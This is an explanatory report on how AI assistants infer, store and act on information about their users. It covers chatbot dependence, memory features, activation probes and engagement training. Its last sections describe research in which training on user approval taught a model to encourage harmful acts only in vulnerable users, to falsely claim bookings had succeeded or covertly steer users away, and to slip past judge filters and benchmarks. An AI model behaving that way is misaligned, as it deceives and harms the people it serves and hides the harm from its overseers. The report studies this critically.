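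The finding about heavy use is only a correlation. Nobody assigned participants to talk for longer, and those who did may already have been becoming lonelier or more attached for other reasons. In Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, Phang calls the findings "correlations from a preliminary study". The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain why participants, on average, became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month. The researchers first measured dependence at the end of week one, so they could not detect any attachment that formed in the first few days.

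The accompanying analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use covered over 3 million conversations and 4,076 survey responses. Phang and colleagues compared the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice users, then examined about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English. Most of these 6,000 rarely or never triggered a given classifier, but a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the share of flagged conversations stayed level or fell for most users and rose for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives caused the rise.

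Data from ordinary use can mislead, as a comparison of the two studies shows. Among ChatGPT users in general, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text. But when the trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, text produced more emotional exchanges. A likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. A company that treated voice use as a sign of dependence might therefore identify many dependent users correctly, but removing voice might not help them.

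### Users' own accounts of dependence

The trial also found that longer daily use was associated with a steeper rise in emotional dependence among people who talked about non-personal topics than among those who chose their own subject. A detector of emotional language would miss this association, because people can become dependent on an assistant without telling it that they are lonely.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who considered themselves dependent still scored, on average, on the "disagree" side of existing dependence scales. Their median response to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1, or "strongly disagree", the same as the other respondents'. The 74 described turning to a chatbot first for almost everything, handing over schoolwork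 and decisions, and losing confidence in their own abilities. Only five of them reported using chatbots for companionship-related reasons.

Most of these people were describing a practical dependence that the emotional scale was not designed to measure, so this doesn't show that the scale is faulty. It shows that the word "dependent" covers at least two conditions, practical and emotional dependence. These can overlap, as with the participant who felt unable to calm down from a strong emotion without talking to a chatbot. If developers checked a detector only against the emotional scale, it would probably miss most of the people who call themselves dependent.

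In the survey, self-described dependent users typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, and their use had increased more. Session length did not distinguish the two groups. In the trial, however, total daily time did predict dependence, so a system that looks only for very long conversations may be using the wrong measure.

People who seek help for compulsive chatbot use describe something closer to addiction. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) found that difficulties with self-regulation, including relapse and attempts to recover, were the most common theme in posts from two Reddit forums about AI harms. One of the forums is for people who feel addicted to chatbots, so its posts can't show how common the problem is. But they suggest that returning to a chatbot after trying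 to stop would be a useful sign to detect.

### How many people are affected

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Its taxonomy separates healthy use from concerning patterns, such as an exclusive attachment that damages the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI based this initial estimate on real traffic and said it could change materially as its methods improved. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the rate has stayed the same, more than 1.5 million of them show possible signs of heightened attachment.

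The estimate is hard to assess because OpenAI did not publish its detection system's error rates. It reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, but they were judging whether the model's replies were desirable, not whether users were too attached. Because the condition is so rare, even a small error rate could distort the estimate. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, they would make up a third of a 0.15% estimate.

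Signs of attachment are much more common on apps built for companionship. *From Reliance to Overreliance*, published in November 2026, examined 114 chat histories that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding fictional roleplay. It looked for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm linked to the relationship with the AI. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but harm appeared in 10.5%.

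The gap is large partly because the list of behaviours is broad. Sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion made up over 60% of the recorded instances, and many people do both without harm. A company that flagged every user who showed any of these behaviours would flag most of the people in this sample. The 10.5% figure also includes harms other than dependence, such as anger at something the chatbot wrote.

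The researchers then tested whether open-weights language models could detect the behaviours, and at least one setup met their standard for 12 of the 14. The two exceptions were compulsive returns to the chatbot and claims of no longer needing to talk to other people, both among the behaviours closest to emotional dependence. The data contained only one example of the first and five of the second, so the test is weak evidence about whether a system could learn to recognise them.

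### Why most flags can be wrong

Because emotional dependence is rare, even a very good detector has a problem. If 0.15% of a million users are dependent, that is 1,500 people. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the dependent users, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it does not flag 99% of the others.

| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
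|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 flags, or about one in eight, are correct, because the 1% error rate applies to people who are not dependent, and they outnumber dependent people by more than 600 to one. For half the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.86%. OpenAI acknowledges the same problem and compares it to screening for a rare disease with an accurate test that still flags more healthy people than sick ones.

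Test results can hide this effect. The companion-app researchers gave their detectors one positive example for every four negatives, and they warn that precision would be different in ordinary use. One behaviour they looked for, distress about the attachment, occurred in only 27 of the 12,726 user messages. A hypothetical detector with 90% precision and 90% recall at the one-to-four ratio would wrongly flag 2.5% of the negatives. With the same recall and error rate on the full data, it would find about 24 of the 27 messages and wrongly flag about 317 others, so only about one flag in 14 would be right. The real result might be better, because the researchers chose difficult cases for half of their negatives.

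The same detector's flags are much more likely to be correct where dependence is more common. If 10% of a million users were dependent, a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 95,000 users correctly and 9,000 wrongly. A company could therefore more easily justify acting on a flag for someone in a support group for compulsive users than on the same flag for a member of the general public.

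Waiting for a second sign also reduces false flags. If the 11,410 flagged users went through another equally accurate check, with errors independent of the first, about 1,354 dependent users and 100 others would remain flagged, so 93% of the flags would be right. The companion-app researchers similarly recommend responding to recurring and compounding patterns of behaviour instead of isolated signals.

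In practice, the errors would not be independent. For example, writing clingy dialogue every night could cause both checks to wrongly flag a novelist. Waiting also delays any response, which matters little for a dependence that develops over months but a great deal in a suicidal crisis. If ChatGPT's parental alerts depend on weeks of history, as the tests suggest, they may spare many families false alarms but miss the first conversation in which a child describes a suicide plan.

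### When the same flag protects or exploits

The best argument for making these inferences is that an assistant has to respond even when a person's situation is unclear. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller might come from a careful parent or from someone in danger, and an assistant that ignores the earlier messages would treat both as the parent. Many people in trouble never say so plainly, so an assistant that acted only on explicit disclosures would fail some of the people who most need help. Researchers need inference too. Phang and colleagues classified millions of chats to find the small group of users with intensely emotional conversations, which an average across all users would have obscured.

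The best argument against detecting dependence is that it shows a company which customers are least able to leave. Milton and colleagues found that self-described dependent users typically used chatbots somewhat more because of the validation they received, while others reported little effect. A company that knew who was dependent would therefore know whom to flatter, and could combine that knowledge with other tactics that prolong conversations. Detection may also discourage people from asking for help. A teenager who learns that a chat about self-harm could reach a parent may stop mentioning it.

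Even a correct flag may not lead to a useful response. Fang and colleagues suggest that as someone's use increases, a chatbot could become more emotionally distant and encourage the person to see other people. But in their trial, heavy users of the neutral voice, which gave the least emotional support, socialised less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text. This is also a correlation, but it is a reason to test whether emotional distance helps dependent users before making it the standard response.

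Whether an inference protects or exploits someone depends on its purpose, how long the company keeps it, who receives it and what happens when it is wrong. The uses below, the last of which is hypothetical, could all start from the same worrying message.

| Use | Purpose | Retention | Recipient | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A more careful reply | To help the user now | The current conversation | The assistant | An unnecessary helpline number |
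| A safety summary | To recognise danger in later chats | A limited time | The assistant in later chats | Unwarranted caution or refusals |
| An alert to a parent | To bring in someone who can help | The parent cannot unlearn it | The parent | A frightened family and a teenager who may stop confiding |
| An offer timed for a lonely moment | To sell a subscription | As long as it is profitable | The company's sales system | An irrelevant offer to someone who isn't lonely |

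A more careful reply is easy to defend even if seven flags in eight are wrong, because a mistake does the user very little harm. An alert to a parent needs much stronger evidence. Safety summaries fall between the two, and whether they are acceptable depends heavily on how long "a limited time" is, which OpenAI does not specify.

Exploitation requires less accuracy than any other use of the detector, as with the weak inferences about depression. In the illustrative example, people on the flagged list are about 83 times as likely to be dependent as users chosen at random. A more accurate detector would protect dependent users better, but it would also make the list more useful for selling to them. Protecting users from exploitation therefore requires keeping the flag, and anything derived from it, out of the systems that a company uses to sell to people or keep them talking.

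## Where inferences are held: model activity, memories and profiles

A company can keep an inference out of its sales systems only if it knows where else the inference is held. Suppose ChatGPT infers from Alice's messages that she is chronically ill. That inference may exist only in the model's internal activity while it writes a reply, or the system may save it as a memory, include it in a running summary of her past chats, or record it in a separate profile that another part of the company uses. The table compares these four places. For saved memories and summaries, it follows OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* as it stood in late October 2026.

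| Place | How long it lasts | Who can see it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model activity | While the model processes the conversation | Whoever runs the model and can record its activity | There is no record to delete, but the same text can produce the inference again |
| Saved memory | Until someone deletes it | The user and the company | Delete the memory and the chat it came from; logs may remain for up to 30 days |
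| Summary of past chats | While the feature is on, with continual revision | The company; the user sees a shortened version | Correct it, delete it or turn the feature off; the original chats remain |
| Separate company profile | As long as the company chooses, within the law | The company, and sometimes the user | Depends on the company and the user's legal rights |

### Probes and steering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weights chat model from Meta, the list has 5,120 numbers. A pattern across many of them might vary with the user's age, even though none is labelled "age".

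A linear probe looks for such a pattern. Researchers collect activations from conversations whose users' ages they know, then fit one weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for one age group and low for the others. The probe turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the activation, θ is the list of weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a toy activation of three numbers (2, −1, 0.5) and weights of (1, 0.5, −2), the weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, which σ converts to a probability of about 62%.

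Steering changes the activation instead of reading it. Researchers add a scaled direction while the model is writing its answer:

x′ = x + N · v

The direction v might run from "young" to "old", and N sets how much of it to add. In the toy example, if v has a length of 1 and points the same way as the probe's weights, adding it once raises the probe's probability from 62% to 94%. The arithmetic guarantees that increase, so learning anything about the model requires checking whether its reply also changes.

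### A dashboard for the user model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tried both techniques on LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had no real conversations labelled with users' traits, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900 conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. To read a trait, they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" after the last message and probed the activation at its final token. On conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

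To steer the model, the researchers trained a second set of probes on the activation at the end of the user's message. For each trait, they asked the model 30 questions and generated two answers to each, steering it towards opposite kinds of user. GPT-4 matched the answers to the right kind of user on 93% to 100% of the questions. Steering also changed some answers in unexpected ways. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the unsteered model suggested both direct and connecting flights, but when steered towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

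The team then built TalkTuner, a chat window beside a dashboard that showed what the model appeared to infer about the user's four traits, with a confidence percentage for each. Users could pin a trait at 0% or 100% and get a new answer. Nineteen people used it while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan.

Many participants experimented with other identities, and nearly half found biased answers. One man kept getting suggestions of dresses and saw from the dashboard that the system had classified him as a woman. He also asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the system planned only eight days. A woman who got better answers after pinning her gender to male said that this made her sad. Five participants said the inferences were uncomfortable to look at, and seven worried about privacy. Even so, when asked how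 much they wanted to see the user model, participants gave an average answer of 6.11 out of 7. The 19 participants were an unusual group, mostly students and researchers, and nine had doctorates.

### Whether the probes found a user model

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (October 2026) tested whether wording alone could explain the high probe accuracy that seems to show LLaMa2Chat infers who its user is. Garg trained a classifier on only the words, word pairs and short runs of letters in Chen and colleagues' conversations, with no data from inside the model.

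| Accuracy | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for reading the trait | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Probe for steering | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Wording alone | 98% | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| Always guessing the commonest answer | 25% | 50% | 33% | 33% |

The classifier identified the traits from the wording about as well as the probes did, probably because Chen and colleagues had instructed the models generating the data to make sure each conversation reflected the user's trait. Some of the cues were unrelated to the trait. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5 conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat conversations, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned how GPT-3.5 plays a role.

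A successful probe could therefore mean that the model has formed a representation of its user, or only that its activity still encodes the words the user typed. Garg concludes that the published accuracies can neither establish nor rule out such a representation. Probes from other research have passed the same kind of test. They were trained to detect whether statements about the sizes of numbers were true, and they also worked on Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while a classifier that used only the wording did no better than chance.

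The dashboard's results with real users are inconclusive. After six turns of conversation, it was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. But all 19 participants had college degrees, nearly all were adults under 65, and 11 were women, so a system that always guessed "college-educated adult woman" would have been right at least 82% of the time. Averaged over all turns, the dashboard was also less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%), like the model that misclassified many of the women in Zaman and Garimella's study of ChatGPT histories.

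### Extracting a user vector

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, September 2026), published a month before Garg's analysis, describes a method that avoids invented users. It uses two identical copies of a model, both of which stay fixed during training. The researchers give the first copy a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as gender, income and emotional state. They treat the resulting probabilities as the model's beliefs about the user, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

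The second copy gets the same questions but never sees the conversation. All it receives is a "user vector" of 128 numbers:

v = A · h

h′ = h₂ + B · v

The matrix A compresses the first copy's activation, h, into the user vector, v. The matrix B adds that vector to the second copy's activation, h₂. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy gives the same answers the model gave after reading the conversation. The second copy receives information about the user only through the 128 numbers in v. The training data came from a pool of about 58,000 texts, roughly 27,000 of them real conversations with chatbots and the rest adversarial prompts.

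To steer a model from "male" to "female", for example, the researchers added the difference between the average user vectors for the two groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, this flipped 78% of the model's answers about the user, compared with 21% when steering with the uncompressed activations and 13% when adding a random vector of the same size. The advantage was smaller in the two other models they tested.

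These results answer part of Garg's objection. A classifier that counts words cannot change what a model writes, so if altering the model's activity changes its answers, that activity contains more than a passive trace of the text. Chen and colleagues' earlier steering experiments also suggested this, and Garg's comparison did not test steering.

The steering doesn't show that the model relies on such a view of the user when nobody interferes. The 78% figure comes from multiple-choice answers about the user, which the researchers trained the vector to reproduce, and the paper gives only a few examples of the effect on open-ended writing. Pushing a model hard towards "female" might make it recommend different films even if it had formed no view of the person beforehand. The steering was also imprecise, flipping an average of 37% of answers about the other 12 attributes. A more direct test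 would be to remove the user vector during ordinary conversations and check whether the replies became less tailored.

Holmov and colleagues also give a reason to distrust probes trained on artificial users. They trained probes on messages with an explicit cue about the user, then tested them on the model's inferences about users in natural conversations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.43. They also decoded the average of all the user vectors, which gave a profile of a middle-income European man, though with low confidence in most of the traits.

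Models probably hold information about their users in a form that can affect their answers, but nobody has shown that it amounts to a stable profile. This information normally disappears when the system finishes with the conversation. It would last longer if a company ran probes on live conversations and logged the readings, which could then be kept like any other record.

### How ChatGPT wrote a saved memory

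Saved memories are ordinary text. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) introduced them as a way to spare people from repeating themselves. The model wrote them with an internal tool called "bio", in roughly these steps:

1. Alice mentions that she has woken up with a fever again.
2. The model judges whether anything in her message would be useful in later chats. Alice can ask it to remember something, but she doesn't have to.
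3. If it finds something, it sends the tool a short note in its own words, such as "User has recurring fevers".
4. The tool saves the note to her account and returns a confirmation. The app tells her that it has updated its memory.
5. In later chats, the system can place the note in front of the model along with her new message.

By the fifth step, the model has only the note, not the conversation it was based on. If the note had been worded "User has a chronic illness", it would contain no sign that this began as a guess.

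People in Europe can demand a copy of their data, and ChatGPT's exports include the memory tool's confirmations. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, obtained the histories that 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States, had exported and donated to research. They traced each confirmation back to the note and the message before it, recovering 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users.

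The system created 96% of these entries without a detectable request. The researchers searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory", and found them for only 84 entries. They may have missed some requests, because their published list of phrases is in English and many participants wrote in other languages. But a larger exploratory analysis, Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found signs of a request for only 0.6% of 12,112 memories from 766 people.

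### What the saved memories contained

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label the entries using definitions from European data protection law and categories from psychology.

| Content | Share of the 2,050 entries | Share of the 65 people with at least one such entry |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Special-category data | 7% | 54% |
| Health data | About 4.5% | 35% |
| Psychological content | 52% | 97% |

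The 28% is the share of memories containing personal data of any kind, most commonly a name. The share containing special-category data, such as health or religion, is 7%. Some press reports treated the 28% as the share with sensitive data, and the paper itself uses the word "sensitive" for that figure at one point. The GDPR defines personal data more broadly than the 28% figure does, as any information relating to an identifiable person. Under that definition, almost any memory attached to Alice's account would qualify, including her preference for short answers.

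The labels are also approximate. Two of the researchers checked 100 English entries by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 74% of the time on average. The share of people is probably more useful than the share of entries, because a typical entry is harmless, but more than half of the people with memories had at least one that contained special-category data.

Many of the entries counted in the 52% are not especially intimate. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire, which the researchers defined to include preferences and goals. One entry counted as psychological because it recorded that the user had learned what a Gantt chart was. Emotions appeared in 153 entries, or about 7% of the total. One of these recorded that a user had been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family.

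### How many memories were inferences

The paper reports that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users said, but this figure is an average of word overlap. In a typical entry, about 84% of the words appeared somewhere in the user's whole history, compared with 47% in the message that triggered it. An entry can easily share words with a long history and still draw a conclusion that the user never stated.

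Dash and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether each entry followed from the history, which is a better test. The model rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. By that measure, about a fifth of the entries were inferences. In one, a request for bands like Nirvana became "User likes Nirvana". In another, a user's request for cheap meals that would give them more energy through the day became an entry that the user wanted to improve his energy levels by changing his diet.

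Both examples are mild, and the true share of inferences could be higher or lower. GPT-4o did not have access to files users had uploaded, so it may have marked some accurate entries as unsupported. But the history it checked against included earlier memories, so a guess ChatGPT had saved would count as support for a later entry that repeated it. Kaneko and colleagues observed a similar process in their simulations, where an assistant's assumptions became part of the session record.

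Memories also describe people who have never used the account. Garimella found that 703 entries (5.8%) contained identifying information about someone else, such as a child's name and age or an ex-partner's behaviour. GPT-5 labelled the entries, and Garimella presents the work as a first pass that still needs checking. The memories also included drug names with doses, and two login credentials copied word for word. Among 577 people with at least three memories, GPT-5 classified 46 as dependent on ChatGPT for mental-health support. A list of memories can thus reveal dependence even without a system designed to detect it.

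### OpenAI's policy on sensitive memories

In February 2024, OpenAI said it was taking steps to steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked it to. Its help pages still contained a similar commitment on 23 January 2026, when Dash and colleagues took screenshots of them.

The donated histories don't fit that commitment. The researchers found 151 entries with special-category data but only 84 requests of any kind. Even if every request had concerned special-category data, 67 of those entries would have been unrequested. Mislabelled entries and missed requests could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, since few people are likely to have used their rare requests only for matters such as health and religion.

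The commitment no longer appears in the main help article. By late October 2026, OpenAI said instead that sensitive information can appear in Memory if users share it, and advised them to review their settings or use a non-personalised temporary chat. This describes the product's behaviour more accurately, but it also leaves users to keep sensitive information out, including those who don't know that the system writes most memories by itself. Another help page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, could easily have misled them, because in mid-2026 it still described saved memories as details the user had "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember.

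### Summaries of past chats

The bio tool is now the older of two systems. In April 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on past conversations as well as the list of saved memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that a background process does this by combining many conversations into a picture of the user, which it keeps revising. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing a much more capable version in early June 2026. Users who still have the option can switch back to the older list.

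The new process can correct outdated memories. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. If it worked as well for health, it might change "Alice is ill" to "Alice was ill in March", fixing a serious fault of permanent lists. But reading many conversations together also lets weak cues add up, such as a fever in March, a cancelled trip in May and a question about sick pay in June.

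OpenAI evaluates memory on whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. None of these criteria covers whether the system should have remembered something at all. In one of the company's sample answers, ChatGPT plans a trip around a user's unusually strict need for air conditioning at night. That need could be a preference or a symptom of an illness, and a system that scores well on all three criteria would carry it forward either way.

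Dash and colleagues' figures describe the older tool, so they don't measure how much sensitive information the summaries contain, but they suggest the amount could be larger. ChatGPT had written a memory after only about 9% of the messages in their sample. When the researchers trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's memory-writing and applied them to the remaining messages too, the share of entries with personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%.

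Users can see less of this system than of the old one. A saved memory was a sentence that Alice could read and delete. The memory summary is a high-level view, and OpenAI says it may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary or drawn from sources it doesn't list individually. ChatGPT can also show which past chats it used for an answer, an improvement described in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* in January 2026, but this list may also be incomplete. Chronic illness could therefore shape the answers Alice gets even if her summary doesn't mention it.

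Choosing "Don't mention this again" for something in the summary makes ChatGPT less likely to bring it up, but doesn't delete the source. If Alice turns off the use of her chat history, OpenAI schedules what it has derived from her past chats for deletion within 30 days. The chats themselves stay, so if she turns the feature on again, ChatGPT can draw the same conclusions from them.

OpenAI treats the new system more cautiously in ChatGPT for Healthcare, where it is off by default and is not covered by the contract for patient data under US health privacy law. OpenAI tells these customers not to enter protected health information while using it. Ordinary users get no such instruction, although they often tell ChatGPT about their own health.

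### Profiles outside the memory settings

A company can hold inferences that never appear among a user's memories, such as OpenAI's age predictions and safety summaries, so an empty memory page doesn't show that the company has inferred nothing. Turning memory off does not stop ChatGPT from using limited safety information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ*. This is reasonable, because a person in danger might have turned memory off for privacy and would still need a careful answer.

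Companies can also use profiles across their other products. Axios reports that Meta can use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise content and advertisements across its services, though it excludes conversations about certain sensitive topics, including health, politics and religion, from ad personalisation. Excluding these conversations does not necessarily prevent sensitive inferences from others. Alice's request for help with a sick-leave email might be classed as work, and her question about cheap, easy meals as cooking, but together they could still suggest that she is ill. Meta would have to disclose more details for outsiders to know whether its systems would draw that conclusion.

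A company can also limit the data it is able to hold. Apple's assistant handles the requests it can on the user's own device and sends harder ones to a system that, according to Apple, uses the data only to fulfil the request and keeps it inaccessible to the company. Axios notes that this can also leave Apple with less history to use for personalisation.

### Connected accounts, screen history and agents

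Assistants can draw inferences from more than what people type to them, because companies now invite users to connect their other accounts. These accounts contain material that nobody wrote with an assistant in mind. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can draw on Gmail and stored files as well as chats. Google's Personal Intelligence connects its Gemini assistant to a person's other Google services.

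One email can be worth more than months of conversation. Suppose that 10% of users have a chronic illness, and that remarks like Alice's are three times as common among them. Her remarks raise the probability from 10% to 25%. If an appointment reminder from a specialist clinic is 20 times as common among people with a chronic illness, and is independent of the remarks, the odds become

1/9 × 3 × 20 = 60/9

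That is a probability of about 87%. The clinic sent Alice the reminder under the norms of medical confidentiality, so that she would turn up. When ChatGPT reads it while helping her plan a working week, the information moves into a different setting, where it may stay. Disconnecting Gmail prevents further access, but chats that have already used the email keep its contents until she deletes those chats, as OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* explains.

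Screen history records what people do as well as what they write. OpenAI announced one such feature, Computer History for the Mac, in August 2026. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* says the feature works only after the user turns it on, and covers the apps and websites the user chooses. It doesn't take screenshots or record sound, and it ignores private browsing, according to IT Brief Australia. Users can pause it and delete any part of the record or all of it.

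A reviewer at MacStories opened one of the resulting entries and found a text file with a title, a list of apps and a written account of a stretch of work. The account included the document the reviewer had been editing, the web page open for reference, the settings the reviewer had checked, and the name of a colleague with whom the reviewer had briefly exchanged messages. A file like this contains a model's inference about what the person was trying to do, as well as a record of their activity. It also names someone who may not know that the feature is on.

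An inference can remain after the data behind it has been deleted. Computer History keeps its temporary event files for up to 48 hours. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes an earlier OpenAI feature that deleted screen captures after six hours while it was running, but kept the memories written from them as unencrypted files that the user could edit or delete. Deleting the raw data quickly protects passwords and private messages that were on the screen, but it also removes the material Alice would need to show that an entry was wrong. If her partner used her Mac to read about lupus, a month later she might find a note about her own interest in lupus and have no way to trace it.

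Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse carry out tasks on a user's behalf, so they can pass information on as well as collect it. Huang and colleagues' hotel example showed how a routine request can reveal diabetes without naming it. An agent with access to Alice's email, calendar and shopping could reveal more, and to more recipients. Even without an agent, OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as where someone lives or what they eat, to write a more useful web search. A fact Alice told her assistant can therefore be sent out in a search query.

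ChatGPT already has one control that keeps contexts separate. In a project with project-only memory, ChatGPT can draw on other chats in that project but not on anything outside it, and it can't use the project's chats in conversations elsewhere. Alice could discuss her health in one project and her job in another. But she would have to set this up before mentioning the fever, and many people don't know a conversation will be sensitive until they are in the middle of it.

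## How training for engagement can single out vulnerable users

Deleting a memory, or keeping it inside one project, limits what an assistant carries into later conversations, but it doesn't change how the model has learned to respond to cues in the current one. If a company trains a model on users' approval, and a few users approve of answers that harm them, the model can learn to give harmful answers to those users and good answers to everyone else. This can happen even if the assistant stores no profile of the user and nobody at the company intends it.

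### Why the highest score comes from targeting a few people

Suppose people ask an assistant about something dangerous they are tempted to do, and 2% of them are gameable, meaning they reward answers that harm them. A safe answer gets an average rating of 0.6 from both gameable users and the rest. An answer that encourages the dangerous act gets 0.9 from gameable users and 0.1 from the rest. These figures are invented, but they show which policy would win if training maximised the average rating.

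| Policy | Rating from the gameable 2% | Rating from the other 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Always harmful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| Harmful only to gameable users | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.606 |

The last average is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.606.

The policy with the highest average rating harms only the gameable users. A company that used it instead of the safe policy would see its average rating rise by just 1%, and someone who read 100 conversations at random would typically find about two bad ones. A model that encouraged everyone would soon attract attention, because most users would hate it.

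Targeting is worthwhile only if the model can tell the two groups apart. Encouraging a gameable user gains 0.3 and encouraging anyone else loses 0.5, so the chance that the user is gameable has to be above 62.5%. Raising that chance from 2% to 62.5% requires cues with a combined likelihood ratio of about 82. A writing style found in 90% of gameable users and 1% of other people would be just enough, with a ratio of 90.

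A model needs weaker evidence that a user is gameable when the harmful behavior is subtler. If mild flattery still earned a reward of 0.9 from gameable users but 0.5 from everyone else, targeting the wrong user would lower the reward by only 0.1. Targeting would then raise the expected reward whenever the chance that a user is gameable was above 25%, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 16.

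A large company could also measure the difference between 0.600 and 0.606. With thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, an A/B test with about 104,000 ratings in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A test of that size is easy to run on a product as widely used as ChatGPT. The result would favour releasing the version that exploits 2% of users.

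### Training a model on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training produces such a policy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weights model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model predicted how satisfied each user would be. The researchers kept the conversations with especially high or low predicted ratings and treated those ratings as thumbs up or thumbs down.

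They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which can learn from separate good and bad examples without needing two answers to the same prompt. The updated model held the next round of conversations, and they repeated this cycle until the ratings levelled off.

The experiment had four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations between them.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
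|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| Booking assistance | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | To play down the risks, so that more users did it |
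| Political questions | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

At first, every simulated user was gameable. The original model almost always behaved well, except in some action-advice conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing in users who preferred sound advice. Background information implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others could make their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while advising the rest appropriately. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share shrank. The trained model gave harmful advice to one user and good advice to another whose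 description differed only in these character traits.

### Why the safeguards worked poorly

For the first safeguard, Williams and colleagues added examples from two public safety datasets to every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini act as a judge and remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a set of written principles, or a five-point scale of harm. Another version used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

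In the booking setting, the judge also changed the form of the harm. It stopped the model from learning to claim false bookings, so the model learned to steer people away from booking at all. A user would eventually discover a false booking, but might never suspect that the model had raised a doubt about the weather in New York to hide a broken tool.

The judge often missed this kind of subtle steering. It was much better at spotting open encouragement of drug use or extreme politics, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations the judge let through.

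Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. On two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark, the trained models often scored about the same as the original, even when every user in training had been gameable. When only 2% of users in the therapy conversations were gameable, the scores did not differ at all. A general test contains few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so the model responds as it would to the other 98% of users. Adding safety data to the training improved the benchmark scores but left the harm in therapy conversations largely in place, which could give a developer false confidence.

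### How much the simulations show

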